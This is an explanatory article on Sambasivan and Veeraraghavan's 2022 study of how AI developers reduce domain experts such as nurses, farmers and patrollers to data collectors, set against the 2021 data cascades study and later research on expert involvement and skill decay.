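# The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development: the 2022 study by Nithya Sambasivan and Rajesh Veeraraghavan

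## What is the study, and what earlier research led to it?

*The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022), by Nithya Sambasivan and Rajesh Veeraraghavan, is a study of how AI developers treat the people whose knowledge they depend on. It draws on 68 interviews with developers, the engineers, researchers and founders who build models and usually decide what data those models need. They concluded that developers use domain experts, people such as farmers and radiologists with working knowledge of the field an AI system serves, mainly to collect data, and blame them when the data turn out badly. They called this deskilling, because developers organise the work so that skilled people do only simple, standardised tasks and their wider knowledge goes unused.

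The paper appeared at CHI, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, the leading conference on human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers and how to design them to suit people). Google's *CHI 2022* (2022), the company's programme for the event, lists the presentation for Monday 2 May. Veeraraghavan was at Georgetown University. The Georgetown India Initiative's profile *Rajesh Veeraraghavan* describes him as an assistant professor of science, technology and international affairs who previously worked at Microsoft Research in India. Sambasivan had founded the human-computer interaction group at Google's research laboratory in India, but seems to have left the company shortly before the conference. The University of Chicago's notice for her 19 April 2022 talk, *All Equation, No Human*, describes her as a former Google scientist. *Inheriting Discrimination*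 (S P, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2022), a paper from that June that she also worked on, lists her as unaffiliated.

### Why low-resource projects need domain experts

An AI model learns from examples, so a model of how malaria spreads in rural Tamil Nadu needs data from rural Tamil Nadu. For many commercial uses, somebody has already recorded the examples for another purpose, such as the years of clicks stored by a website, but nobody has a comparable record of how far people in a rural district walk to fetch water. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, used that contrast to explain why AI projects run into trouble in low-resource settings, meaning places or fields with little existing digital data, money or infrastructure for such a project.

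Data collected elsewhere often cannot make up for missing local data. One clean-energy developer in the United States began with satellite data from the country's northeast but could not apply the model at the target site, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. Sambasivan and colleagues found that 74% of the developers they interviewed had collected data from scratch through partners in the field. The American developers mostly started from satellite images, sensors and public datasets, while most of those in India and in East and West Africa had to gather their own data. Many of these developers admitted that they were unprepared to do so, and some gave up on their projects. In *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a summary on Google's research blog, Sambasivan (2021) wrote that the extra work of defining and hand-curating a dataset makes it hard for developers in lower-income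 countries even to begin.

Field workers such as nurses, forest patrollers and farmers tend to record the data for AI projects, often on top of their usual jobs. They are domain experts, and among the few people who can say what the records mean. A developer may not know what a fractured bone looks like on an X-ray, or which stretch of forest a poacher would choose. Such judgements determine the "ground truth", the answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. If those answers are wrong, the model learns the mistake.

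### The 2021 data cascades study

The 2021 paper, by six researchers at Google, is the direct predecessor of the deskilling study. It examsines data work, which means collecting, labelling, cleaning and documenting the data a model learns from. Between May and July 2020, the team interviewed 53 AI developers for about 75 minutes each. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer brought a set of topics but let the conversation depart from it. The developers lived in or worked mainly on projects in India (23), the United States (16), and East and West Africa (14, including ten in Nigeria). Twenty-eight worked at startups, 16 at large companies and nine at universities. Forty-five were men.

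All the developers worked on high-stakes AI, where errors can harm people or other living things. Health was the largest field, with 19 developers, followed by food and agriculture with ten. Others worked on loans, landslides, air pollution or poaching. The team recruited through developer communities, mailing lists, personal contacts and referrals from participants. This is a sensible way to find people in a small profession, but it does not produce a random sample.

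Sambasivan and colleagues defined data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", which leave technical debt over time. In the upstream stages of a project, developers decide what data they need and collect it. In the downstream stages, they test a model and put it to use. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992. It compares flaws that build up in software to a loan that gathers interest, because they cause more work the longer they stay.

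Eye-disease detection is a simple example. Developers trained models on clean images because these produce high scores. In use, small specks of dust on the images were enough to make the models miss the disease. The developers' usual measurements had not revealed the problem, since metrics such as accuracy measure the whole system's performance and show little about the underlying data. Some cascades took two or three years to discover. The authors still judged most of them avoidable, given early checks and enough money, time and access to experts.

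Ninety-two per cent of the participants (49 people) had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% (24 people) had experienced two or more. The first figure needs some care because the interviewers asked directly about the effects of data quality, and the definition of a cascade is wide enough to include anything from wasted effort to a patient whose disease goes undetected. It is the share of developers who described such an event, and doesn't measure how many AI projects go wrong or how badly.

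The authors then sorted the cascades into four types by root cause. A developer could report more than one type, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. The head counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages and the size of each group.

| Type of cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with physical world brittleness | 54.7% (29) | 56.5% (13) | 42.9% (6) | 62.5% (10) |
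| Inadequate application-domain expertise | 43.4% (23) | 47.8% (11) | 57.1% (8) | 25% (4) |
| Conflicting reward systems | 32.1% (17) | 30.4% (7) | 57.1% (8) | 12.5% (2) |
| Poor cross-organisational documentation | 20.8% (11) | 17.4% (4) | 35.7% (5) | 12.5% (2) |

The most common type, physical world brittleness, has little to do with experts. Wind shifts a traffic camera and the model stops detecting violations, or a drop of oil blurs a slide and the model misclassifies the blur as cancer. The least common type involves missing records about the data. A robotics developer lost four months of medical data because collaborators had changed the format without understanding its context, while an aquaculture team saved a large dataset because somebody's field notes included the time of a lunch break. The deskilling study grew out of the other two types, inadequate expertise and conflicting rewards.

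### Decisions without the experts

The authors use "inadequate application-domain expertise" to mean that developers had to interpret data from a field they did not know. The developers threw out records, corrected values, merged datasets or restarted data collection, sometimes without asking anyone who knew the subject. Several did work with domain experts, but the experts mostly collected data or helped when something had gone wrong, and few took part from beginning to end.

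The clearest example comes from a developer in wildlife conservation in India, whose team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After the team deployed it, patrollers who worked in the area disputed the predicted locations. The developers sat down with the patrollers only after this, and learned that most of the poaching attacks were missing from the data. The model had learned the pattern of the recorded attacks, which differed from the actual pattern of poaching.

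The error itself could have caused harm. The patrollers were already short of resources, so each patrol sent out on a bad prediction would have left another area unguarded, and poachers could have moved there. The authors present this as a risk and do not report that it happened.

A standard test would not have caught the problem. Developers usually train a model on part of their data and check its predictions against the rest. Suppose a forest has 100 attacks and the records contain 30 of them. A model trained on 24 could predict the other six correctly, and the developers would still know nothing about the 70 that nobody wrote down. Sambasivan and colleagues used poaching to make the general point that how well a model fits its data does not show how well the data fit the world. Wildlife developers told the researchers that they had to go back afterwards for basic facts: where the water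 was, whether an area was farmland or forest, and whether a person in the data was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher. A patroller could presumably have told the developers at the start that these things mattered.

Other cases in the group involve disagreement among experts. A developer who built credit and insurance models in India trained them on insurers' past decisions, and estimated that 10 to 15% of those decisions had been wrong. Two assessors could judge the same claim differently. A closer partnership with experts would help less here than it did in the forest, because it would reveal their disagreement without resolving it.

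This type of cascade affected 57.1% of the developers in the African group (eight people), 47.8% in India (11 people) and 25% in the United States (four people). Two more Americans with a similar story would have raised the US figure to 37.5%. It is plausible that the problem is worse in poorer countries, since the Americans more often had existing data to start from, but the groups are too small to show how much worse.

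### Extra work without extra reward

The second cause that directly involves experts is a conflict of rewards, which 32.1% of participants reported. Developers wanted complete and regular data, but the people who supplied it had patients to see, crops to tend or forests to patrol, and projects seldom paid them properly for the extra work. One developer in Indian healthcare also noted that a clinician who spends a long time typing in data is not attending to the patient.

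A founder of an Indian health startup recounted why a community health worker, who earned 3,000 rupees a month, had lost interest in the data. At first the worker had done everything asked and collected good data, but the salary stayed the same, as it would have if the data had been bad. Careful recording took time and brought the worker no reward, so one would expect a reasonable person's data to get worse. Senior managers in partner organisations, however, often gained from the same projects through joint publications or press coverage.

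Paying people to collect data did not always solve problems with its quality. In a few projects, field workers made up data because they were unpaid or were paid per task. In a few others, high payments led people to collect too many examples of some kinds, which skewed the dataset.

Some data problems also arose because the people collecting the data didn't know its purpose, which developers had often failed to explain. One health project in India needed recordings of at least ten minutes, but between 25 and 30% were too short to analyze until the team talked to the doctor about why the length mattered. An American wildlife developer complained that people in the field kept forgetting to reset a GPS app, so it logged a position every hour instead of every five minutes, as the model required. The missing readings damaged what the developer called "my whole ML algorithm", though a reminder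 in the app might have prevented the loss.

The most hopeful case comes from a researcher in Indian healthcare, whose team trained its field partners and gave them indicators that showed the quality of the data as they collected it. The researcher said that quality improved. There is no figure for the improvement and no comparison group, so we can't separate the effect of the indicators from that of the training or of the added attention. The case does count against the idea that field workers produce poor data because they are careless by nature.

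Sambasivan and colleagues also mention in passing a few data collectors who gained specialised knowledge from AI projects and went on to start businesses, for instance in seed identification. These cases matter for the later argument because they show that data collection for AI does not have to narrow a person's work.

Most of these developers cared about data, and the authors largely blame the way they handled it and its suppliers on what the profession rewards. New models bring publications and jobs, while careful data work is slow and hard for an employer to see. University courses rely on small, tidy datasets and seldom teach students how to collect their own. The teams with the fewest cascades worked closely with domain experts and field partners, ran their models often, documented their data and monitored incoming data. Because they did all of these together, it is impossible to tell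 from the interviews how much the contact with experts contributed.

### Limits of the 2021 study

Because of the pandemic, Sambasivan and colleagues did every interview by video or telephone. They would have liked to watch developers at work, but travel restrictions prevented this, so they relied on what developers reported about their own projects. They argued that these accounts were valid because they had approached each theme through several questions and asked for examples. They attributed the small number of women interviewed to the make-up of the industry and the limits of their sampling.

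Two of the researchers read all the interviews independently and developed the categories, which the team then refined in discussion. The team did not calculate how often two readers would classify an interview the same way, because they saw the categories as part of the process of analysis rather than its product. Qualitative researchers often take that position, but it fits less well here because the team also used the categories to calculate percentages, which they reported to one decimal place.

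The choice of participants is a bigger problem for studying expertise than any of these. The team interviewed AI developers, so the health worker's complaint is reported by a startup founder, and the patrollers' objections by the developer whose model they rejected. A patroller might explain the missing attacks quite differently.

In their discussion, the authors described the labour that goes into data as "lopsided", benefiting developers at the expense of domain experts and field partners. Sambasivan went further in the Chicago talk of April 2022, presenting data, expertise and fairness as parts of one inquiry over several years and describing domain experts as "reduced to data-entry operators". The paper with Veeraraghavan is mainly about that reduction, and its 68 interviews were again with developers.

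## What did the study find, and does "deskilling" describe it?

Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan used 68 interviews to study how AI projects in low-resource settings organise the work of domain experts, which they thought researchers understood poorly. Sambasivan also led the earlier data cascades study, which used the same kind of interviewee, so the 2022 study develops that work and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of it.

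### Four ways of seeing an expert

The developers cast the experts as data collectors and asked them for repeatable, standardised tasks. On a health project, a nurse might fill in the same fields for every patient. Some standardisation is unavoidable, because a model learns by comparing examples and can't easily compare blood pressures that every nurse has written down differently. The objection is that the developers wanted little else from the experts. *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (Díaz and Smith, 2023) summarised the finding as a failure to recognise expertise, in which developers treated the workers as non-essential. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) added that these workers had insights into the difficulties of data collection and problem formulation (deciding what a model should predict and how people should use it).

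When the data were poor, the developers blamed the experts' work habits. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan sorted the developers' views of domain experts into four categories: corrupt, lazy, non-compliant, and the dataset itself. In ordinary usage, a corrupt expert cheats for gain, such as by inventing records when a project pays for each one. A lazy expert skips work. A non-compliant expert does the work but doesn't follow the instructions. That label would fit the 2021 complaint about field staff who kept forgetting to reset a GPS app.

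Seeing an expert as the dataset is a different kind of mistake, because the developer is not accusing the expert of anything. The developer seems to treat a radiologist, for example, as a store of correct answers to copy, and so would not think to ask the radiologist whether the question makes sense.

It is easy to accuse people wrongly when you see only the data they record. Suppose a clinic's only blood-pressure cuff breaks, so a nurse leaves the blood-pressure field blank for a week. A developer looking at the spreadsheet could call this laziness, or non-compliance if the instructions were to fill in every field. But the blank is the most accurate entry the nurse could make, and a rule against blanks would encourage the nurse to invent numbers.

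The developers then turned to disciplinary measures to manage the experts, hoping to get better data. *Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare* (2020), a paper from a separate project in India, gives an idea of what such measures can involve. It describes software that scores how diligently community health workers collect data, and proposes combining the scores with training, nudges and audits. Such measures may catch careless recording, but they don't fix a confusing form or an impossible workload, so they work best where the worker is the cause of the bad data.

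### From records to deskilling

The argument that connects these findings begins with the model's purpose, which is to make a judgement that experts now make, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The model needs examples, so the developer asks radiologists to label several thousand scans. Each label records a radiologist's conclusion but not the reasons for it, such as a comparison with last year's scan or the knowledge that one hospital's machine produces a shadow that looks like disease.

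A radiologist who helps with the design might ask the developer to include the earlier scans, or point out that doctors would rather know which patients need a second scan. A radiologist who only labels images has no chance to raise these points, so the project depends on the radiologist's expertise but uses only a small part of it. Díaz and Smith describe a tension between trying to emulate human expertise and practices that devalue the same expertise in people, an observation they credit to Sambasivan's 2021 work.

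Disciplining the experts could make this worse. If a developer responds to odd entries by restricting what the form accepts, the experts have fewer ways to show what they know, and the developer has more reason to think of them as data collectors.

Experts can lose influence in this way even when developers respect them. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a project based on a large language model, the development team valued the experts' input. The experts still found that some of their reasoning about teaching was lost because the team's simulator used short written responses.

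The claim that this arrangement treats experts badly is separate from the claim that it produces worse models, and the first could be true without the second. A model trained only on labels may read scans very well if the labels are sound and the developers asked the right question. In the poaching project from the 2021 study, however, the patrollers knew about attacks that were missing from the data, and careful labelling could not have supplied them. The arrangement probably reduces model quality most where someone still has to work out what to record, as is usual in low-resource settings. Sambasivan and colleagues noted that some developers could collect their data only once, as in a survey of farmers or an underwater exploration, yet could not always involve an expert. If such a survey leaves out an important question, the team may not be able to ask it later.

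### The debt to labour-process theory

"Labour process", "deskilling" and "surplus labour" are terms from Marxist studies of work. The best-known account of deskilling is *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, an American writer and former coppersmith. Braverman argued that managers gain control over skilled work by separating its conception from its execution. They study how a craft worker does a job, move the planning into an office, and hand back simple tasks. A machinist who once decided how to cut a part now watches a machine follow a program that somebody else wrote. The employer can then hire people at lower wages, and the workers who remain have less say because management now holds the knowledge.

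AI projects like those Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan describe divide the work similarly. The developers decide what to predict and record, and the experts do the recording. Díaz and Smith use "deskilling" in much the same sense, citing the 2022 study and Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book on computers in the workplace, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, for the term.

Braverman's machinist, however, lost the skilled job, while a farmer who records crop data for an AI project still decides when to plant. The developers have deskilled the farmer's part in the project, but farming itself takes as much skill as before. The farmer's case would match the machinist's if the finished model took over the farmer's decisions, as would a radiologist's if a hospital used a model to replace its radiologists with cheaper staff. Interviews with people building models are a poor way to find out whether that happens.

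Some data collection is skilled work. The 2021 paper by Sambasivan and colleagues drew on research by Møller and others, who had found that clerical staff in hospitals do complex and skilful data work. The charge of deskilling depends on whether the people who collect the data have any say in what they collect.

Surplus labour, in Marx's sense, is the work people do beyond what it takes to cover their own wages. If a worker produces the value of a day's wage in five hours but works for eight, the employer keeps what the worker produces in the other three. The nearest equivalent in these projects is the data that field workers record on top of their jobs for no extra pay, as the Indian community health worker in the 2021 study did. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan want AI development to account for this labour. The term fits a company that sells the finished model better than it fits a charity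 with nothing to sell, although a university team that makes no money may still gain publications from other people's unpaid work.

### Were the developers right to blame the experts?

Some of the complaints may have been accurate, since a few projects in the 2021 study did receive fabricated data. But fabrication, poor incentives and badly explained tasks can leave a dataset looking much the same, so a team has to investigate before it blames anyone.

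A badly designed task tends to produce the same errors in different people's work. If nurses at ten clinics all misread the same question, the question is the likely cause, and rewording it should help without any change of staff. When poor incentives are the cause, the same person's records get worse as the workload grows or the hope of payment fades, and they should improve if the project pays for the hours. To confirm that someone made up a record, somebody usually has to go back to the village and ask whether the visit took place.

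The team behind the Indian diligence software compared its predictions with independent observations by monitors from a partner charity, who watched health workers on site in Rajasthan. *Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare* reports that 67% of the predictions matched. In another 17% of cases, the researchers concluded that the software had correctly identified poor diligence that the monitors had missed, which raised their figure for correct detection to 84%. The 67% figure is safer, because the additional cases count as successes only if the software was right and the monitors, who were there, were wrong. Still, the test suggests that careless recording is a real problem and that a project can detect some of it. The test doesn't explain the carelessness, which may come from indifference or from having forty other patients waiting.

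Explanations can also overlap. If a project pays for each record and a worker invents some, the worker is corrupt and is also responding to an incentive the project created. Dismissing the worker would leave that incentive in place for the next one.

The 2022 interviews can't settle such cases because they give only the developers' side. They are better evidence of how developers think, since people are unlikely to call their partners lazy in front of a researcher unless the view seems fairly normal to them. But an interview with a developer doesn't measure a nurse's skill or show how well the model would have worked if the nurse had helped design it. To test that, researchers would need to compare projects that were alike except for the experts' role.

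### Deskilling and skill decay

Many people now use "deskilling" to mean skill decay, the loss of ability through relying on a tool. A Scientific American article used the word this way and cited a survey of American health workers, in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI.

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied this problem among cancer specialists. They followed an AI system through its first year of routine use at a hospital group with five sites in North America. The system, which they call RadPlan, drafts radiotherapy plans that aim to control a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Clinicians review each draft and can change it. The researchers worked with 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, eight hospital administrators and seven dosimetrists,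 the specialists who draw up the plans. They held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better, but some staff began to check less. One dosimetrist, who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. A senior oncologist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. To stay in practice, one clinician made at least one plan a week without the AI, and a physicist started a weekly bet in which colleagues tried to predict RadPlan's output and the closest won a free coffee.

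This is a weak measurement of lost skill because the staff were judging their own decline, and the only direct check was an informal workshop exercise in which "a couple of dosimetrists" made a plan from scratch. Ehsan and colleagues report that it took them longer than it used to, but give no timings from before RadPlan arrived. They also attribute a remark from the exercise to a participant they list elsewhere as a physicist. There are firmer numbers from another part of medicine, where the rate at which doctors detected precancerous lesions without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

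The oncologists who use RadPlan keep the final decision but may lose some of their ability to make it well. The farmers and nurses who supply data in the 2022 study are in almost the opposite position, because they have little say in a model that should draw on their expertise but, as far as anyone knows, have not lost any of it. To test for skill decay, a researcher would compare how clinicians perform without the tool with how they performed before they had it. To find deskilling in Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan's sense, the researcher would ask who chose the variables and whether a nurse who objected to the form could get it changed.

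Some of the cancer specialists Ehsan and colleagues studied feared becoming "button-pushers", and one thought administrators might come to see clinicians as expensive supervisors for the AI. If a hospital reorganised their jobs on that basis, it would be deskilling in Braverman's sense, and clinicians who no longer planned treatments would probably get worse at it. The researchers saw no such reorganisation during their year at the hospital.

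"Deskilling" is therefore a fair name for what the developers did to the experts' role in AI projects. But it could mislead readers into thinking that the farmers became worse at farming, which the interviews do not show. "Underuse" would have been harder to misread.

### What the authors want instead

Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan argue that developers should enrol domain experts as "full-range technical experts" who help to create both the datasets and the models. For example, a nurse would help to choose the questions on a form before anyone fills it in, and could question the model's purpose as well as correct its errors. The proposal to account for surplus labour is less specific. It might mean paying for the hours, crediting the contributors by name, or giving them a share of the earnings from the model, and these would cost very different amounts.

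Partnership takes time, which field workers already lack. A nurse who resents filling in an extra form may not want to attend design meetings either. Díaz and Smith list other obstacles from earlier research: developers have to learn an unfamiliar field, consulting experts is expensive, and what an expert says may not be in a form a model can use. Experts also know things they can't readily put into words, so including them in design meetings won't bring out everything they know.

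Smaller changes may also help. A few developers in the 2021 study taught field partners and their systems' operators about data, and told Sambasivan and colleagues that the operators' trust in the system and comfort with it eventually led to better data.

The work with the cancer specialists shows how much effort a closer partnership can take. Ehsan and colleagues advised on AI projects for months, expecting nothing in return, before the clinicians trusted them enough to take part. The clinicians then helped design an addition to RadPlan that showed who had made which treatment decisions, when and why, so that staff could see where colleagues had overruled the AI. Money mattered little to the oncologists, but it would matter much more to a community health worker on 3,000 rupees a month, for whom partnership without paid hours would be more surplus labour.

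## How has the study been cited, and do later studies agree with it?

The closest follow-up to the 2022 study is a pair of literature reviews by Díaz and Smith, who work at Google Research and the University of Texas at Austin. They cited the study's account of deskilling and looked for the same pattern in machine-learning researchers' papers about their own systems.

Published papers are a useful check on interviews. A developer asked about bad data may remember the worst project, or repeat a complaint common in the office. Someone writing a technical paper has to say who labelled the data and who tested the system, and usually isn't thinking about deskilling. Other researchers can also reread the papers and repeat the count.

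### Experts in published research

Díaz and Smith searched dblp, an online bibliography of over six million computer science publications, for titles containing phrases such as "domain expert" and "human expert". They kept the papers that described building a machine-learning system or part of one. For each, they recorded how the researchers decided who counted as an expert, when the experts took part and what they did.

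The 2023 review covered 96 publications. In 38, the researchers gave no criteria for choosing the people they involved. They might mention medical experts, for instance, without saying whether these were heart or eye specialists. In 25, experts labelled data or were recorded themselves. Only two had an expert help decide what the system should do or how its algorithm should perform.

The 2024 review covered 112 publications, 51 of which gave no criteria. In one paper, the "experts in biology" who tested a system were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The second review used the same bibliography and much the same method as the first, so it is better to read it as a fuller version than as a separate confirmation. It gives a more detailed account of what the experts did:

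| Experts' role | Instances |
|---|---|
| Supplied data, for example by labelling it | 37 |
| Explained or checked facts, usually without further discussion | 32 |
| Used or tested the system | 29 |
| Advised on the problem without designing the model | 18 |
| Were observed or recorded as a source of data | 8 |
| Wrote an official source that developers extracted data from | 7 |
| Helped decide what the system should do or how it should work | 4 |

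A publication can appear in more than one row of the table, which leaves out 11 instances in which experts had no direct role or an unclear one. Díaz and Smith contrast 84 instances in which experts supplied data or facts with 22 in which they had some input on goals and design. The 84 appears to include the seven official sources, even though nobody had to ask an expert anything in those cases. The 22 matches the number of advisers and designers combined, but advisers by definition had no direct part in designing the model. The most reliable figure is the four times experts helped formulate the problem, in a collection where 98 publications referred to experts.

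Even that figure may be too low, because papers may leave out informal advice, such as a doctor telling the developers that they were predicting the wrong thing. But researchers who put the word "expert" in a title probably care more about expertise than most researchers do, which makes the low count more striking.

The search by title is a bigger problem for comparing the reviews with the 2022 study, because a developer who thinks of a nurse as a data collector is unlikely to write a paper with "expert" in its title. The reviews therefore probably missed many of the people Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan were concerned about. Most of the experts in the 2024 review worked in professions with fairly good pay and status. The search was also limited to publications in English. Papers are a poor source of evidence on whether developers blame experts, since few researchers would describe their nurses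 as lazy in a paper. The reviews support the claim that experts have narrow roles, but they can't show what developers think of those experts.

In discussing deskilling, Díaz and Smith argue that projects mostly drew on experts' textbook knowledge. One exception in the review is a team that asked clinicians who had treated sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to make decisions in simulated cases from their experience instead of medical guidelines. Díaz and Smith also take the missing criteria as a sign of deskilling, which is less convincing because a team can describe its experts badly and still have listened to them.

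### Devalued work and failed systems

The reviews cover how researchers build systems, but not what happens when an employer makes people use one. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examines this in American social work, home healthcare and school teaching, where most workers are women and pay is low for the skill involved. It reviews existing research and draws on the team's more than ten years of work with people in these jobs. It does not cite the 2022 paper but describes a similar problem.

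A failure loop begins when managers and developers underestimate what a job involves and overestimate what AI can do. They leave the workers out of the design, so the system does not suit the work. When the workers object, the developers take this as evidence that the workers do not understand the technology. The workers' standing falls further, which makes it easier to leave them out of the next project.

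The clearest case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives social workers a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report of child maltreatment. The developers trained it to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, but the social workers' training and the law required them to judge the immediate risk to the child. A social worker could have pointed out this mismatch at the start, but the developers asked for social workers' views only after building the model, mainly through surveys that checked whether the workers had understood a short training session. One worker said that when they later sent in feedback on the scores, "[We] are told why we're wrong."

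That response resembles the way developers in the 2022 study blamed experts for bad data, though here the dispute was about a finished system. Kawakami and colleagues found that commentators had similarly blamed the limited use of classroom technology on teachers being too old, uninterested or incompetent. But some teachers had good reason to limit their use of it, because an AI tutoring system let each pupil move at a different speed, while the teacher had to keep the class close enough together to discuss the same material.

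In home healthcare, researchers more often neglected the workers. A literature survey from 2022 found only nine studies of technology to support home health aides, who help elderly and disabled people with tasks such as washing and cooking. In seven of the nine, the aides were just one of several groups of intended users.

Kawakami and colleagues developed the idea of failure loops from these three occupations, so the same cases cannot also test it. They chose occupations they already knew, and all three have low status. For a stronger test, researchers could look for devalued occupations where AI projects went well and respected ones where they went badly in the same way.

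### Teams that valued their experts

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* is an ethnography in which respected experts still lost some influence. It follows three developers at a private American university for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 as they built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching, with help from the consultants who normally gave that advice. One of the researchers joined the team, observed about 71 hours of its work and interviewed developers and experts, which makes it possible to compare what the developers said with what they did.

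The developers first wanted to record real consultations. They gave this up because recording could have damaged the trust between consultants and lecturers, and the teaching centre saw no direct benefit. Instead, they built a simulator that played a lecturer, and 18 experts typed replies to it. This produced just over 130 conversations, too few to train the model. The developers used them as a pattern for 1,000 artificial conversations, but ran out of time to check these directly before training the chatbot on them.

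The experts had more influence over how the team judged the chatbot. The developers planned to have a second language model score its answers, and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to improve the scoring criteria. Several experts found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. They also couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores, so most of their edits were small. The developers later asked experts to score the chatbot's answers, but the task was so tedious that the developers took it over.

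Nobody in this account called the experts lazy, but much of their work still consisted of supplying examples, because they had little time, the format was clumsy and they were told too little about how the AI worked. One expert, a teaching scholar from the centre, set the project's vision and requirements, while most of the consultants joined for particular tasks. The study covers one team at one university, so it can't show how common this arrangement is.

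*Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) contrasts more sharply with the 2022 findings. It covers eight AI systems already in use in farming, health, education and law across seven countries, including India, Kenya and Colombia. The researchers interviewed ten developers and seven domain experts, and concluded that skilled people mattered more to safe and effective systems than technical expertise alone.

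The experts often caught errors that a developer would have missed. In a system that gives farmers veterinary advice, experts found that questions about lambs brought up treatments for goats, because the Tamil words are similar. In a project to assess children's reading, the team first recorded children with noise-cancelling microphones. The model then did badly in the noisy places where assessments happen, and the team had to collect its data again. People who regularly assess children could presumably have predicted the noise.

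All this took a lot of work. The reading project gathered about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children, and 2,900 volunteers spent 475 hours labelling samples. Another project built a system that writes lesson plans in India. Teachers had to review roughly 800 plans for each of six grades, or 4,800 in every state that used the system, and repeat the review whenever the curriculum changed. One of the project's domain experts worried that it could not keep up these reviews.

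Varuvel Dennison and colleagues recommend that developers and local experts work as equal partners from start to finish. Their evidence is encouraging, but it comes from projects that had already reached users, and projects that ignored their experts may have failed before anyone could study them. Two of the four researchers had helped build three of the systems, although a colleague with fewer ties to the participants did the interviews. The "domain experts" were practitioners with 10 to 35 years of experience who coordinated the work and passed on users' needs. They were closer to the field than the developers, but the researchers did not interview the health workers or farmers themselves. The people who collect the data may not feel like equal partners even if the coordinators do.

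The type of system may explain some of the difference from 2022. Most of these projects used a language model that looked up answers in a collection of approved documents. The team needed someone to choose the documents and notice when they were out of date, which gave experts ongoing work, unlike labelling a fixed set of images. These projects show that experts can have a larger role even when there is little local data, though this doesn't contradict what developers told Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan.

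### Developers who came to depend on experts

*When the Machine Meets the Expert*, a 2021 paper by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, is the most direct challenge to the idea that AI developers simply exclude domain experts. Van den Broek and Sergeeva spent two years studying the development of a machine-learning system for hiring at a large international organisation. The developers initially aimed to take the hiring experts out of the process because they believed an algorithm could find the truth in the data without them.

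They did not manage it. As developers and experts worked with the system, both began to reconsider how they reached their own conclusions. The developers alternated between excluding and including the experts' knowledge, and both groups ended up with a way of hiring that combined machine learning with human expertise. Van den Broek and Sergeeva conclude that machine learning and human expertise depend on each other.

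A researcher who had interviewed the hiring developers only at the start would have heard a plan to do without experts, and might have reported it as their settled view. The developers Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan interviewed for the 2022 study may also have changed their minds later. A single interview would not show this, since it can cover only what has happened so far. The hiring study follows change closely, but in only one organisation.

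AI developers at a large multinational fashion company faced a related difficulty. They needed the knowledge of store managers and of the staff who allocate stock, but had no formal authority over them. The developers drew out that knowledge in one project but failed to do so in another. Both projects took place in the same company, so its general culture is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

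### How much does status explain?

These differences may arise because developers listen to experts who have the power to refuse, an explanation that evidence from the United States partly supports. The social workers in Allegheny had to use the screening tool, and some feared for their jobs if they disagreed with it too often. Judges who receive a similar risk score for defendants can ignore it without that fear. Doctors ignored many of the tools researchers built for them, and Kawakami and colleagues argue that this gave developers a reason to start consulting doctors.

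But experts who can reject a finished tool may still have little say in shaping it. Most of the experts in the 2024 review had good jobs, yet they rarely helped to formulate the problem. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan's own study included radiologists, who have high status. Rejecting a tool also doesn't always teach developers anything. Some teachers abandoned a tutoring system that didn't suit their classes, but Kawakami and colleagues doubt that this changes how developers work, because schools and developers can keep blaming the teachers.

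Two of the health systems that Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied show why status is hard to separate from workload. CataractBot answers questions from eye-surgery patients in India, and doctors check every message before a patient sees it. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers and passes the ones it can't answer to local experts who are not doctors. CataractBot's arrangement worked well, but with ASHABot, replies often came too late and some patients left without advice.

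The doctors had higher status, but their task was also easier to fit into their day because they were already answering patients through WhatsApp groups. The local experts received a new job on top of their existing ones, and higher status would not have given them more time for it. The local experts' patients were also waiting for an answer, while the eye patients expected a busy doctor to take some time.

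Control over something the developers need also seems to matter. The university's teaching centre could keep its consultations private, so the developers had to find another way to get their data. A nurse whose manager has already agreed to share the clinic's records has no such choice. This bargaining power often comes with status, but a low-paid group could gain it through a union. That is one reason Kawakami and colleagues advise researchers to work with unions and pay for workers' time instead of relying on managers for access.

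### Specialists paid by the hour

AI companies now also hire doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write example answers and grade what models produce. These companies know they need the specialists' judgement and pay for it, whereas many field workers in the 2022 study recorded data unpaid, on top of another job. The papers Díaz and Smith reviewed in 2024 rarely mentioned pay.

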